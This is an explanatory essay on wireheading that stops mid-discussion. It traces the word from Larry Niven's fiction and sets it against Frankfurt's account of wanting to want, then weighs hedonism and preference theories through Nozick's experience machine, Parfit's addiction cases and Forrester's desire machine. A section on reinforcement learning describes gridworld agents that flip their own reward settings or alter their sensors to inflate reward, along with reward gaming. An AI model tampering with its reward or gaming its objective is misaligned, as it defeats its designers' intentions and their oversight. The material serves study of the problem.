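# Wireheading and Meta-Wants: Whether to Choose What One Wants to Want

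## What wireheading is, and what it means to want a want

Wireheading means getting reward by acting directly on the reward system, without achieving the things that the reward normally tracks. The standard example is a person with an electrode in the brain. Suppose a surgeon offers Ruth an implant that will give her steady bliss for the rest of her life, while nurses feed her and look after her health. Ruth is training as a carpenter, and she wants her sick brother to recover. Once the implant is on, she will no longer want to be a carpenter or want her brother to recover, and she will not miss these wants. She will have no wish to switch the implant off, and if anyone asks whether she is glad she agreed, she will sincerely say yes.

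Philosophers use cases like Ruth's to test theories of what makes a life go well. AI researchers also use the word "wireheading" for a fault in machines that learn from reward, where the score rises without the task being done. An analogy from AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, fits both uses. In it, a counter in the agent's head determines how satisfied the agent is with its situation. The counter normally goes up when the agent achieves something, but in wireheading, something turns it up directly.

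### Where the word comes from

The American science-fiction writer Larry Niven wrote a murder mystery about a man addicted to a device that stimulates his brain, though Niven was not the first to imagine one. *Galaxy* magazine published the novella in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", and later printings call it "Death by Ecstasy". It opens in 2123 with Owen Jennison, a former asteroid miner, who has starved to death in an armchair in a Los Angeles apartment. A cord runs from the wall to a black cylinder in the top of his skull. The cylinder, called a "droud", is a transformer that feeds current to the pleasure centres of his brain.

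In Niven's world, people have little sympathy for those addicted to electrical current. As SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025) recounts, anyone who has a droud put in knows that addiction will follow, so the addicts have only themselves to blame. The detective, Jennison's old friend Gil Hamilton, does not believe that Jennison chose this, and suspects that somebody wired him up and kept him there. Jennison's corpse is grinning, but Hamilton notices that the grin is just the shape of the skull under dried skin, so it doesn't help settle the question.

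People commonly credit the 1969 novella with coining "wirehead", but the word may be slightly newer. In *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one contributor browsed the novella and found only "current addiction", but did find "wirehead" in "The Defenseless Dead", another Gil Hamilton story, from 1973. Someone browsing can miss a word, so the earlier date could still be right. Another contributor remembered wireheads in William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but gave no page. The thread also mentions a Cordwainer Smith story from April 1959, "Golden the Ship Was–Oh! Oh! Oh!", which has the device but not the word. AISafety.info instead traces the term to experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send current to their own brains. Niven's stories refer to those experiments.

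Writers on AI later adopted the word. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of learning agents, cites work on the wireheading problem going back to Steve Omohundro in 2008. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues gave "wireheading" as the common name for this failure, which they thought particularly difficult to avoid. More recently, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) applies the word to artificial learners whose reward has a ceiling, somewhat as hunger does. The AI literature also has a second, less common usage, in which the wireheads are people. In some thought experiments, a powerful AI with the goal of making humans happy achieves it by drugging or wiring them.

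### Wanting, and wanting to want

Ruth's implant would change what she wants, and she would know this when she agreed to it. Her choice is easier to describe if we separate wants about the world from wants about wants.

Ruth, a smoker, wants a cigarette. She also wants her brother to recover. Both are first-order desires, meaning wants for something other than a want. But Ruth also wishes that she did not crave cigarettes. This is a second-order desire, or meta-want, because it is about one of her own wants. When she stands outside the tobacconist's, she wants to go in and also wants to walk past, and she wants the desire to walk past to be the one she acts on. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who set out this scheme in 1971, called that kind of want a second-order volition.

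A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe Frankfurt's example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it. Second-order desires and volitions also differ logically, because Ruth can want to act on her desire to walk past only if she already has that desire, whereas the doctor may have no craving at all.

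Frankfurt held that having volitions makes a creature a person. He called a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but does not mind which of them moves it. Animals and small children are wantons on this view. So is an addict who never considers whether to be driven by the craving, even one who plans cleverly to get the next dose. Ruth is an unwilling addict because she wants not to be driven by her craving, though it still drives her.

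Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction. He would crave the drug whatever he thought about it, so his will is not free. But Frankfurt said he still takes the drug freely, because he endorses the desire that moves him. Ruth under the current would look much like the willing addict, except that the implant would supply the endorsement along with the desire. The Pomona notes raise the general question of whether, if freedom consists in harmony between one's will and one's second-order volitions, it matters how that harmony came about. Ruth's case depends on the answer, which Frankfurt's definitions do not settle.

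### Reward in a machine

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, takes in some information about its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that whatever led to high numbers becomes more likely. Since a good move may pay off only later, designers usually train for a discounted total,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

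where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Reward" is a technical word here. It names a number that drives learning, and it does not imply that the program enjoys anything.

The reward function is the rule that turns what happens into a number for the agent to maximise. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt and colleagues use the term *implemented* reward function for the actual object that takes in information about the state of the world and puts out that number. This object is a piece of code or machinery in the same world as the agent, so it may be within the agent's reach.

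A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), has a small worked example. An agent moves around a grid and pushes objects into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there and do not want rocks. Write d for the number of diamonds it delivers and k for the number of rocks. The reward is then

R = a·d + b·k

and the designers set a = +1 and b = −1. But the settings a and b are stored on the grid itself, and an agent that stands on a setting flips it between −1 and +1.

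Suppose the grid holds two diamonds and eight rocks. An agent that leaves the settings alone does best by delivering the diamonds and ignoring the rocks, for a reward of 2. An agent that first steps on the rock setting can deliver everything and collect 10, but the rule the designers intended would score that result as 2 − 8 = −6. This is reward tampering, which means changing the reward function, its inputs or its output. The *AIXIjs* demonstration includes a cruder version, in which a tile lets the agent alter its own sensors so that every reward reads as the largest number the software can safely represent, about 10¹⁶.

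Reward hacking, the broader term, means scoring well on a reward function in any way the designers did not intend. Much of it involves no tampering. Suppose that in the same grid, the agent cannot change the settings, and the rule gives a point each time a diamond enters the goal area. An agent might repeatedly knock a diamond out and push it back in, scoring a point each time. The reward function works as written, but it poorly states what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), call this reward gaming, to distinguish it from tampering.

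Africa and Ting, in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), point out that the ordinary cases require a better specification of the task, whereas wireheading requires systems in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. In the grid example, a better formula for R would not help if the agent could still stand on the settings.

But better specification has limits too. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call an imperfect reward function "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected score on the true one. They prove that if the agent may behave in any way, including at random, two reward functions that rank behaviour differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. So a designer can narrow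 the gap between the rule and the intention, but as long as a gap remains, some behaviour will exploit it, though a given agent may not find it.

A utility function, which is easy to confuse with a reward function, is the rule an agent uses to rank possible futures when it plans. Both produce numbers, but the reward function is part of the world and scores events after they happen, while the agent applies its utility function beforehand. In the grid, an agent that ranks futures by the reward signal it will receive prefers the flipped setting, because it gives a reward of 10 instead of 2. An agent whose utility function counts diamonds minus rocks gives that same future −6 and stays off the tile.

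*AIXIjs* treats a reinforcement learner as a signal-ranking agent, for which wireheading is rational almost by definition. But AISafety.info notes that proponents of shard theory, a view about how training shapes an agent's values, consider wireheading unlikely.

The term "wireheading" has several meanings. *Causal Machine Learning* uses it only for rewriting the code of the reward function. It calls falsifying the function's inputs "input tampering" and influencing the people whose judgements train the function "feedback tampering". *AIXIjs* applies "wireheading" to an agent that alters its sensors. The wider sense, which covers all reward tampering, is better for comparing machines with people, because an electrode in a brain does not correspond neatly to any single line of code.

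### Two theories and three devices

Hedonism is the theory that how well a life goes for someone depends only on its pleasure and pain. Preference theory, also called desire satisfactionism, is the theory that it depends on how far the person's desires are satisfied. A desire is satisfied when what the person wants happens, even if they feel no satisfaction. If Ruth wants her brother to recover, and he recovers in another country without her ever hearing of it, her desire is satisfied.

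If hedonism is true, Ruth's implant seems to be exactly what she should choose. Preference theory's implications are less clear, because they depend on whether the desires that count are the ones she has now or the ones she will have once the current is on.

Philosophers have imagined two other devices that resemble the wire but do different things. Robert Nozick described the experience machine in 1974. *In Defense of Happiness* explains that it stimulates the brain so that people feel they are living an ideal life, falling in love or writing a great novel, and cannot tell the experience from the real thing. For decades textbooks treated it as a refutation of hedonism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, though experimental work since about 2010 has put that verdict in doubt. In *The desire machine*, Forrester (2024) imagines a device that changes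 people's desires until they match reality perfectly, and uses it to argue against preference theory.

| Device | What it changes | What it leaves alone | What would happen to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wire | What she feels | Her beliefs about the world, and the world | She is blissful, and knows that her brother is still ill |
| The experience machine | What she believes is happening | The world outside the machine | She believes that her brother has recovered, and he has not |
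| The desire machine | What she wants | Her beliefs about the world, and the world | She knows that her brother is still ill, and no longer wants it otherwise |

The surgeon's offer combines the wire with something close to the desire machine. With a plain wire, Ruth could be in bliss and still wish, for her brother's sake, that she had refused. The implant removes that possibility. Forrester's device fits a person's desires to the world as a whole, while the implant gives Ruth one overriding desire, for the current to continue, and supplies the current.

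Her agreement before the operation is therefore different from her approval afterwards. She agrees based on the wants she already has, including her wants about what to want, but she approves based on wants the device gave her. A contented person's opinion of her own life is usually good evidence about it, but this woman's approval is weaker evidence because the surgeon could have predicted it before operating.

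Wireheading raises two questions. The first is whether a wireheaded life is good for the agent living it. The second is whether the agent's own approval can answer the first, given that the electrical current would have produced that approval however good or bad the life was.

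## The wirehead as an argument against hedonism

If hedonism is true, Ruth should apparently accept the implant. Many philosophers think accepting it would be a mistake, and that hedonism is therefore false. The argument comes mainly from two books published a year apart, whose authors drew different conclusions.

### Smart's electrode operator

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart was a utilitarian, who judged actions by their consequences for everyone's welfare. In the first half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his book with Bernard Williams, he asked whether good consequences are just pleasant ones. He took his test case from the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner, whose rats would neglect food to press a lever that sent electric current to their brains. Smart imagined a human version, a bald man with several electrodes in his skull, one for the pleasure of sex, one for eating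 and one for drinking.

A hedonist can object to this life without giving up hedonism, because some pleasures lead to a net loss of pleasure. A man at the switch all day might neglect everything else, and if everyone joined him the human race might die out. To meet these objections, Smart imagined an electrode operator who does a full share of work at the office or factory, comes home to a few hours at the electrodes, and suffers no after-effects. He then supposed that medicine, engineering and farming had advanced so far that most people could spend most of their time this way without going hungry or getting sick. He thought a pure hedonist would have to call this the society we have been striving for.

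In 1962, I. J. Good had already used the same rats to argue that hedonism is absurd. Smart himself concluded that "happy" is partly a word of approval. The operator is contented and enjoys himself, but Smart argued that we can call him happy only if we are also content at the prospect of being like him, and at present we are not. He compared this with a cable car he once rode up a precipice. When he bought the ticket he knew that he would soon wish he hadn't, yet he would have been annoyed if anyone had refused to sell him one. The operator's case is the reverse, since a man can dread becoming an operator tomorrow while knowing that he will be perfectly contented then.

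Smart thinks moral judgements express attitudes, so in his view two utilitarians who disagree about the operator may differ only in an ultimate attitude. Someone who thinks there is a fact about whether the wire is good for Ruth will want to know whether today's dread or tomorrow's contentment is the better guide to it, and Smart's analysis of "happy" does not help answer that question.

### Nozick's machine

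In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine whose customers float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They choose two years of experiences from a library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, people want to do things, not only experience doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in the tank is not brave, kind or witty. Third, the machine confines them to a world no deeper than people can construct.

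He then imagined better devices, a "transformation machine" that would turn people into whatever sort of person they wished to be and a "result machine" that would bring about any result in the world that they would have produced. These machines disturbed him because they would live people's lives for them. He concluded that something besides our experiences matters to us, and suggested that it might be living our own lives in contact with reality.

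In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick changed the offer to a lifetime on the machine and strengthened his claim. He wrote that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He did not object to using the machine for a while.

### The argument in steps

Applied to the wire, the argument is short:

1. If hedonism is true, the wired life is the best life for the person who lives it.
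2. The wired life is not the best life for that person.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The conclusion follows, so a hedonist has to reject premise 1 or premise 2. Premise 1 looks safe, since we can stipulate as much pleasure as we like. (Whether real electrodes cause pleasure is a question for neuroscience.) Premise 2 needs support, and philosophers have usually defended it by pointing out that people would refuse.

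In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) explain how that support is supposed to work for the experience machine. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their responsibilities to others, prefer reality. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation of why it matters to them in this way is that it is good for them. Either explanation could fail, and Weijers and Nicholls think the first does, because surveys suggest that many people just prefer to stay where they are.

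### Why the wire is the purer test

The experience machine deceives its user, and someone could object to it for that reason alone. Nozick made this objection in 1989 with the case of a man whose friends only pretend to admire his work and whose children secretly detest him. The wire requires no false beliefs, so if Ruth's life under the current is poor, something other than deception must make it so.

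The machine also supplies much more than pleasure. Inglis (2021) points out in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that it offers a rich life of experience, possibly including the pursuit of truth, beauty or philosophy, so a person could accept it without being a hedonist. Inglis proposes a machine closer to the wire, which gives only pleasure, and asks whether we should want a future with everyone connected to it. But a question about everyone invites moral judgements, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Asking about Ruth alone makes it easier to consider only what is good for her. Even then, we have to suppose that other people will look after her brother, because otherwise she may be refusing for his sake.

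Even without deception, Ruth's life would be open to several objections. She would be passive, doing almost nothing, and would never become a carpenter. Her experience would also be narrow, with one feeling in place of the curiosity, frustration, grief and pride of an ordinary life. Nozick wanted a life that happiness is "a fitting response to", but Ruth's bliss would not be a response to anything she had done or seen.

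Smart's operator, who keeps his job and uses the current in the evenings, helps to separate these complaints from a dislike of electricity. His pleasure has the same source as Ruth's, so anyone who pities her but not him must be objecting to what her implant pushes out of her life.

The complaint about narrowness also shows that the wire and the machine challenge different claims. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases his case for hedonism on an "experience requirement", that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects her experiences. If fame could benefit us without affecting our experiences, he argues, it could benefit us after death, yet Van Gogh's posthumous fame did not make his life any less unfortunate. The experience machine challenges this requirement, because its users lose touch with reality without feeling any loss. The wire does not,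 since nearly everything Ruth gives up would have affected her experience. But Bramble also needs the step from "only experiences count" to "only pleasures and pains count", which he takes for granted, and the wire challenges that step. A person could agree that only experience matters and still think a varied inner life better than a monotonous one with more pleasure.

### Is the judgement against the wire reliable?

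Several hedonist replies target premise 2. In *In Defense of Happiness*, Matthew Silverstein argues that Nozick confuses two meanings of "matter". Saying that something matters to us can mean that we care about it or that it makes our lives better, and the one does not imply the other. Silverstein imagines a world in which tobacco companies have made cigarettes so addictive that nearly everyone wants to smoke for its own sake, gets no enjoyment from it, and refuses a cure. Wanting to smoke does not make smoking good for them. Similarly, Ruth's reluctance does not prove that the implant would be bad for her.

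Silverstein also suspects that other values distort the judgement. A life on the machine may seem ugly, or a waste of human abilities, and we may mistake this for a judgement that the life is going badly for the person living it. The point applies at least as well to the wire, since a life on the wire contains even less to admire.

His main argument is that the judgement comes from a learned want. People learn repeatedly that deception ends in suffering, so they come to want contact with reality for its own sake, even where it brings them no happiness. This want serves them well in the real world, but it didn't develop to handle cases like the experience machine. Bramble reports that Roger Crisp has also suggested explaining such intuitions away by their origin, whether in evolution or in conditioning by pleasure.

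This explanation does not fit the wire as it stands, because a wirehead is not deceived. A hedonist could say instead that people have learned to fear idleness and addiction, which usually end badly. Kaufman (2012), in *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences*, similarly suggests that perhaps we think less of the pleasure of drugs only because drugs tend to damage people's lives overall. Smart had offered the same kind of explanation for our horror at a deluded sadist, alone in the universe, who enjoys believing that other people are being tormented. Smart wrote that a child who got an electric shock with every taste of cheese would come to find cheese disgusting.

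These explanations show how the judgement against the wire could be mistaken, but not that it is. Silverstein goes further and argues that, since our desires all grew out of experiences of happiness, the best explanation is that happiness is the only thing good for us in itself. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, rejects this step with an analogy. Even if we have our values because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, it does not follow that we should trust the judgement that reproduction is good more than any of our other value judgements. A further difficulty is that our approval of pleasure presumably has an evolutionary history too. If such a history discredits the judgement that Ruth's life is poor, it also threatens the judgement that her bliss is good for her.

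Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, warns that our intuitions do not always reflect what a thought experiment stipulates. We may agree that Ruth will never be bored or neglected and still react as though she will be, so the thought experiment has to describe in concrete detail what rules out boredom and neglect. Rawlette expects that this may make the reaction less negative.

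### Comparing lives instead of choices

Refusing a life does not show that it is worse. Baber (2008) argues in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed* that Nozick's question presupposes preference theory, because only someone who thinks that satisfied preferences make a life good should accept people's choices as the test.

Lin, a critic of hedonism, wants an argument against it that does not depend on what people would choose or value. Two people, A and B, could have lives that feel exactly the same from the inside even though B has spent his in an experience machine. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for the people living them. If A's life is better, hedonism is false. Lin thinks this gives us some reason to reject hedonism but does not decisively rule it out.

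Weijers and Nicholls object that A gets reality as a "freebie", without losing any pleasure. They argue that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should prefer A's life as a precaution, so the preference reveals little about how valuable reality is. This criticism of Lin seems too strong, because Lin asks which life *is* better, and caution is a reason to choose a life but hardly a reason to judge it better. Weijers and Nicholls reply that choosing a life and judging it better are, in most cases, the same.

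Lin's comparison cannot be applied directly to the wire, because a wired life and an unwired one never feel the same. The nearest version would compare Ruth under a weak current with Ruth as a carpenter who gets exactly as much pleasure over her lifetime. If the carpenter's life seems better for her, the quantity of pleasure is not all that matters to how well her life goes. But in this version Ruth gives up no pleasure to be a carpenter, just as A gave up none to live in reality. The surgeon's actual offer avoids this problem, because Ruth would gain a great deal of pleasure and give up almost everything else for it.

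### Can a hedonist rank the wire lower?

Other hedonists reject premise 1. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are higher than others, which is why he thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Smart offered a rough analogy, in which the value of an experience is a product,

x × y × z

where x is its pleasantness and y and z are its other qualities. Suppose the wire scores 100 for pleasantness but only 0.1 for each of the others. Its value is 1. An afternoon of carpentry that scores 10, 1 and 1 has a value of 10, so Ruth should keep her tools.

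The difficulty for hedonism is that y and z measure something other than pleasantness. Smart therefore placed Mill between the hedonist Jeremy Bentham and G. E. Moore, who thought some experiences good even without pleasure. If a hedonist replies that a higher pleasure is just a different feeling, then a better electrode could in principle supply that feeling, and the wirehead is again an objection to hedonism.

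Bramble's version applies more directly to wireheading. He discusses Fred Feldman's example of Porky, who spends his life on obscene pleasures in a pigsty and never suffers or gets bored. Bramble argues that purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves to how well a whole life goes. Porky's pleasures soon become repetitive, unlike those of love, learning and art, which keep changing. On this view, Ruth's first days under the current might be worth something to her and the next forty years worth nothing.

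This gives the hedonist a real answer, but one that is hard to accept, because it implies that a familiar morning coffee, enjoyed just as much as ever, is worthless in itself. Bramble accepts this, and says that such pleasures are still useful because they refresh us and keep us going until new ones come along. Pain is a harder problem, because a tenth year of the same headache surely makes a life worse. A hedonist who discounts repetition would have to explain why it removes the value of pleasure but not the badness of pain.

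Feldman treats pleasure as an attitude. He points out that the drowsy warmth of sunbathing and the taste of a cold beer do not feel alike, so they may have in common only that the person likes them. If that is right, an electrode that produced a sensation Ruth did not care for would give her no pleasure, and a hedonist would not recommend it. The surgeon's implant, however, makes her glad of the current, so it produces the attitude as well as the sensation.

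Feldman also proposed forms of hedonism in which a pleasure counts for less if its object is false. These handle the experience machine but not Ruth, because she is pleased about the current, which is real. Discounting pleasure in trivial or unworthy things would cover her case, but her well-being would then depend on the worth of what pleases her, when hedonism was meant to explain it by pleasure. Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues that such adjusted theories fail, starting from the claim that a person gains something good whenever she feels a pleasure. That claim is also a problem for Bramble, unless a pleasure can improve a moment without improving the life it belongs to.

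### Accepting the wired life

Some people accept that the wire would be good for Ruth. Kaufman's first reaction is negative, but he sees no real reason to discount pleasure from electrical stimulation. If some brain activity corresponds to the joy he values, producing it directly should if anything be better, because the joy would be purer and more intense. He imagines people saving up for the wire as a kind of retirement, and a charity paying for those who cannot afford it.

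Those who take this view can accuse their opponents of treating disgust as an argument. That is fair against anyone who merely recoils, but opponents who point to Ruth's lost projects have given a reason. Hedonists also rely on intuition when they assume that bliss is good for her. Silverstein quotes D. W. Haslett, who asked why something that makes no difference to our experience should make us worse off. This question is hard for critics of the experience machine, but critics of the wire can avoid it because Ruth's work and her brother's company would have changed how her life felt. They do have to explain why those experiences would be worth more to her than the greater pleasure that replaces them.

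Kaufman's own doubts begin with compulsion. He pictures a society in which most people take the wire at thirty and a few holdouts refuse, and asks whether the government should wire them by force, since they would be so much happier. He finds the idea repellent, and wonders whether preferences matter in themselves. A hedonist could reply that forcing the wire on the holdouts would be wrong even though it would be good for them. But the holdouts object because they do not want the wire, and if only pleasure and pain count, what they want has no bearing in itself on what is good for them.

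## Wireheading and theories that measure well-being by satisfied preferences

People refuse the wire because they do not want it, which a preference theorist can treat as decisive even though a hedonist must treat it as irrelevant. According to preference theory, Ruth's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and she wants to become a carpenter and to see her brother recover. A plain wire gives her neither of these, only pleasure. So a preference theorist can tell Ruth to turn the surgeon down without any theory of higher or repeated pleasures.

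Philosophers usually credit preference theory with the same advantage in handling the experience machine. In *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism* (2017), Lowe and Stenberg argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is a serious problem for preference theory too. Bramble had questioned the conventional view a year earlier. Suppose Ruth's cousin Tom cares only about how his life feels. He would get everything he wants on the machine or the wire, so preference theory implies that his life there would be excellent. Anyone who thinks life in Nozick's tank is poor will probably think the same of Tom's. Preference theory gives Ruth a reason to stay off the wire only because of what she happens to want, and the surgeon's implant changes what she wants.

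### Counting desires that someone has installed

To say whether the implant would benefit Ruth, a preference theorist has to compare two lives in which she wants different things. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) explained why we cannot use only the preferences a person ends up with. Suppose someone stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. This doesn't show that he had the better evening, because he might never have regretted going to the party either. Parfit proposed considering the preferences he would have had in each alternative. If he is very glad that he read but would have been only mildly glad that he went to the party, then reading gave him the better evening.

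By that rule, we judge Ruth's wired life by the desires she would have in it. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, accepts the rule but describes a case that might tempt someone to reject it. A billionaire offers to move you permanently to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to meet and a career that bores you. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of this and stop missing your old life. Your old life is fine, but many of your desires in it go unfulfilled. If we judge each life by the desires in it, the new one can easily count as better.

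Parfit's own example of an installed desire involves no pleasure. He imagines injecting you with a drug, after which you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful. It would become very painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but he gives you ample supplies, so you never have to wait. The injections do not feel good or bad either, and your life is otherwise unchanged. You would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you always regret it, but only mildly, since the main inconvenience is carrying the drug around.

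What Parfit calls a Summative theory gives each satisfied desire a positive number and each frustrated desire a negative one, according to its intensity, and adds them up. He gives no figures for the addict, but small ones will do. Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 10, the daily wish to be cured has a strength of 2, and the original wish not to become an addict had a strength of 5. The first week of addiction then changes your total by

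7 × 10 − 7 × 2 − 5 = 51

and each later week adds 56. On a Summative theory, Parfit has done you a favour. He thinks this is implausible, and that one need not be a hedonist to believe that having and fulfilling such desires does you no good.

Ruth's implant would score even higher on this sum, because she would want the current at every moment, always have it, and have no regrets to subtract. The sum might also leave out her wish for her brother's recovery, which would weaken her case for refusing. Parfit held that if he wants a sick stranger to recover, and the stranger recovers without his ever knowing, he does not benefit. He therefore preferred a "Success Theory", which counts only desires about one's own life, such as Ruth's wish to be a carpenter. Heathwood thinks this restriction excludes too much, since a fan's life seems to go better when the team wins.

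### Preferences about a whole life

Parfit's solution to the addiction case was to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's morning craving is a local desire, but his wish not to be an addict is a global preference, which he formed after considering the cravings. Since he has global preferences against the drug both before and after the injection, a Global theory implies that the drug makes his life worse.

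Global preferences also keep a dull life from counting as better just because it is longer. Parfit compares fifty superb years with an indefinite number of years that are barely worth living. If a superb year scores 100 and a dull one scores 1, the dull life has the higher total after 5,000 years. Parfit does not believe the dull life would be better, and he would probably prefer the fifty years whichever life he had.

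In both examples, the person has the same global preference in either life. Suppose Parfit adds a second drug, which makes you deeply glad to be living an addict's life. Without the injections, you prefer your ordinary life with a strength of, say, 6. With them, you prefer the addict's life with a strength of 9. If we settle this conflict as Parfit settled the one about *King Lear*, the stronger preference decides, so a drug that makes you glad enough makes the addict's life better for you after all.

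Ruth's implant already includes the equivalent of the second drug. Her approval of her wired life is a global preference, and the surgeon can make it as strong as necessary. A defender of the theory could reply that people have little control over their global preferences, so this problem will hardly ever arise, but Parfit rejected a similar defence. He discussed a man who would rather count blades of grass than do important mathematics. He argued that if we accept that such a preference could be bad for the man, even in an imagined case, we have already abandoned the theory, whether or not it ever goes wrong in practice.

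### The desire machine

Forrester makes the problem more general. His desire machine performs minor neurosurgery, and the patient comes out wanting everything that actually happens. Since she never wants anything to be different, she loses all motivation and becomes lethargic. Yet all her desires are satisfied, so preference theory seems to imply that she was right to go in. Forrester is asking only whether the machine would actually be good for her, whatever her evidence suggests.

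Whether these theories favor wireheading depends on how they evaluate a change of desire. One way is to judge the change by the desires a person has before it. If Ruth wants coffee tomorrow, she will tend to get some, and if she stopped wanting it, she would be less likely to have any. Judged by her present desires, losing this one would be bad for her, and the same is true of almost any other. This standard implies that she should not wirehead, but it also implies that children make a mistake when they stop wanting to be astronauts.

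The alternative is to use the desires she would have afterwards. Each possible new desire would then count in favour of acquiring it, so Forrester suggests breaking the tie by choosing whichever is easier to satisfy. Someone who could come to want either a trip to Mars or a woodworking hobby has reason to choose to want the hobby. But by that reasoning it is best to want what is already the case, which is what the machine makes her want.

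Judging by prior desires may not be quite as restrictive as Forrester suggests. A child may want to grow up, just as a smoker may want to lose a craving. Some changes of desire would therefore pass. A harder question is why the desires a person has now should have this authority. Parfit quotes Henry Sidgwick's suggestion that a man's good is what he would *now* want if he foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences. If we ask Ruth before the operation, this formula probably supports refusing. If we ask her the day after, it supports the wire. (Sidgwick himself went on to reject the formula.)

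More information might not remove the disagreement. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood points out that a fully informed person could still change what they want for its own sake. Ruth might know all the same facts before and after the operation.

### Coherence as a way out

A preference theorist might try to rule out the machine by requiring desires to fit together. Forrester lists some plausible requirements:

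- One should not want something and also want its opposite.
- One should not want what one knows to be impossible.
- Someone who wants each of two things should want both together.
- Someone who wants an end should want the means to it.
- One should not want something while wanting not to want it.

A change of desire would then be rational if it made a person's existing desires more coherent. The machine would fail this test because it replaces most of her desires at once instead of adjusting them.

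Forrester's first objection is that the idea copies a model of how we revise beliefs but leaves out an important part. Observation gives us new information that keeps our beliefs tied to the world, but nothing obviously does this for desires. The philosopher Dale Dorsey has proposed that people's judgements of lives they have actually lived could play this role. But someone in the desire machine would judge her life excellent, and each person has only one such judgement to work from.

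Forrester also argues that coherence rules out too much and too little. It would rule out the change in a person's desires between age five and adulthood, which does more than make them coherent but isn't wrong. It would allow a person to have no desires at all, which is perfectly coherent, and it would allow Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia, which fitted well with his other desires.

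Third, coherence can at most show that one should not enter the machine, not that life there is worse. Someone who had always lived in the machine would have more satisfied desires than the rest of us, so her life would still be better according to preference theory. It would be strange to tell Ruth, for her own sake, to refuse a life that would be better for her.

The implant makes the appeal to coherence look even weaker. Once the current is on, Ruth has one dominant desire, she approves of having it, and nothing else she wants conflicts with it. She meets the requirements better than a smoker who wishes she did not smoke. A surgeon could also change Ruth's desires one at a time, so that each new desire fitted with her existing ones.

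### Weighting desires by how fitting they are

Forrester's own solution gives desires a standard of correctness. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, and admiration is fitting if its object is admirable. He thinks desires present their objects as good, so a desire is fitting to the extent that its object is desirable. The more fitting a satisfied desire is, the more it adds to well-being. The machine's patient comes to want every injustice in the world, and she is content never to attempt anything. These desires are unfitting, so she gains little from satisfying them.

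Suppose fittingness ranges from 0 to 1. Ruth's desire to be a carpenter has a strength of 8 and a fittingness of 0.9, so satisfying it is worth 7.2. Her implanted desire for the current has a strength of 10 but a fittingness of only 0.1, so satisfying it is worth 1. She should refuse the implant. But if the surgeon can raise the strength of the implanted desire to 100, satisfying it is worth 10, more than satisfying her desire to be a carpenter. Forrester allows that perhaps no desire is completely unfitting. If so, his theory also needs a limit on how much strength can count, or a strong enough implanted desire could outweigh anything.

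The proposal gives up pure subjectivism, the view that only a person's own desires determine what is good for her. Forrester accepts this but argues that the departure is only partial, because what is desirable may differ from one individual to another. It is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him. But Ruth could be fully informed, consistent and sincere, and still be wrong about how much her satisfied desires are worth to her.

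That is a substantial concession, given why people find preference theory attractive. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, says the theory's most important motivation is Peter Railton's requirement that what is good for a person must connect with something the person would find attractive. Forrester's theory meets this requirement, since nothing benefits Ruth unless she wants it. But it also needs an account of what makes things desirable, and it now relies mainly on that account to rule out the wire. Someone who already has a list of desirable things might wonder why Ruth's desires still matter, though Parfit took seriously the idea that a good life needs both desirable things and the desire for them.

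### Arneson's pill and Rawls's bare persons

The desire machine's patient is lethargic, which may be what puts people off. Richard Arneson's 2006 version avoids this. He imagines being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him stop caring about all of this and want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He knows that it would give him more satisfaction over his lifetime, and he would be busy and contented.

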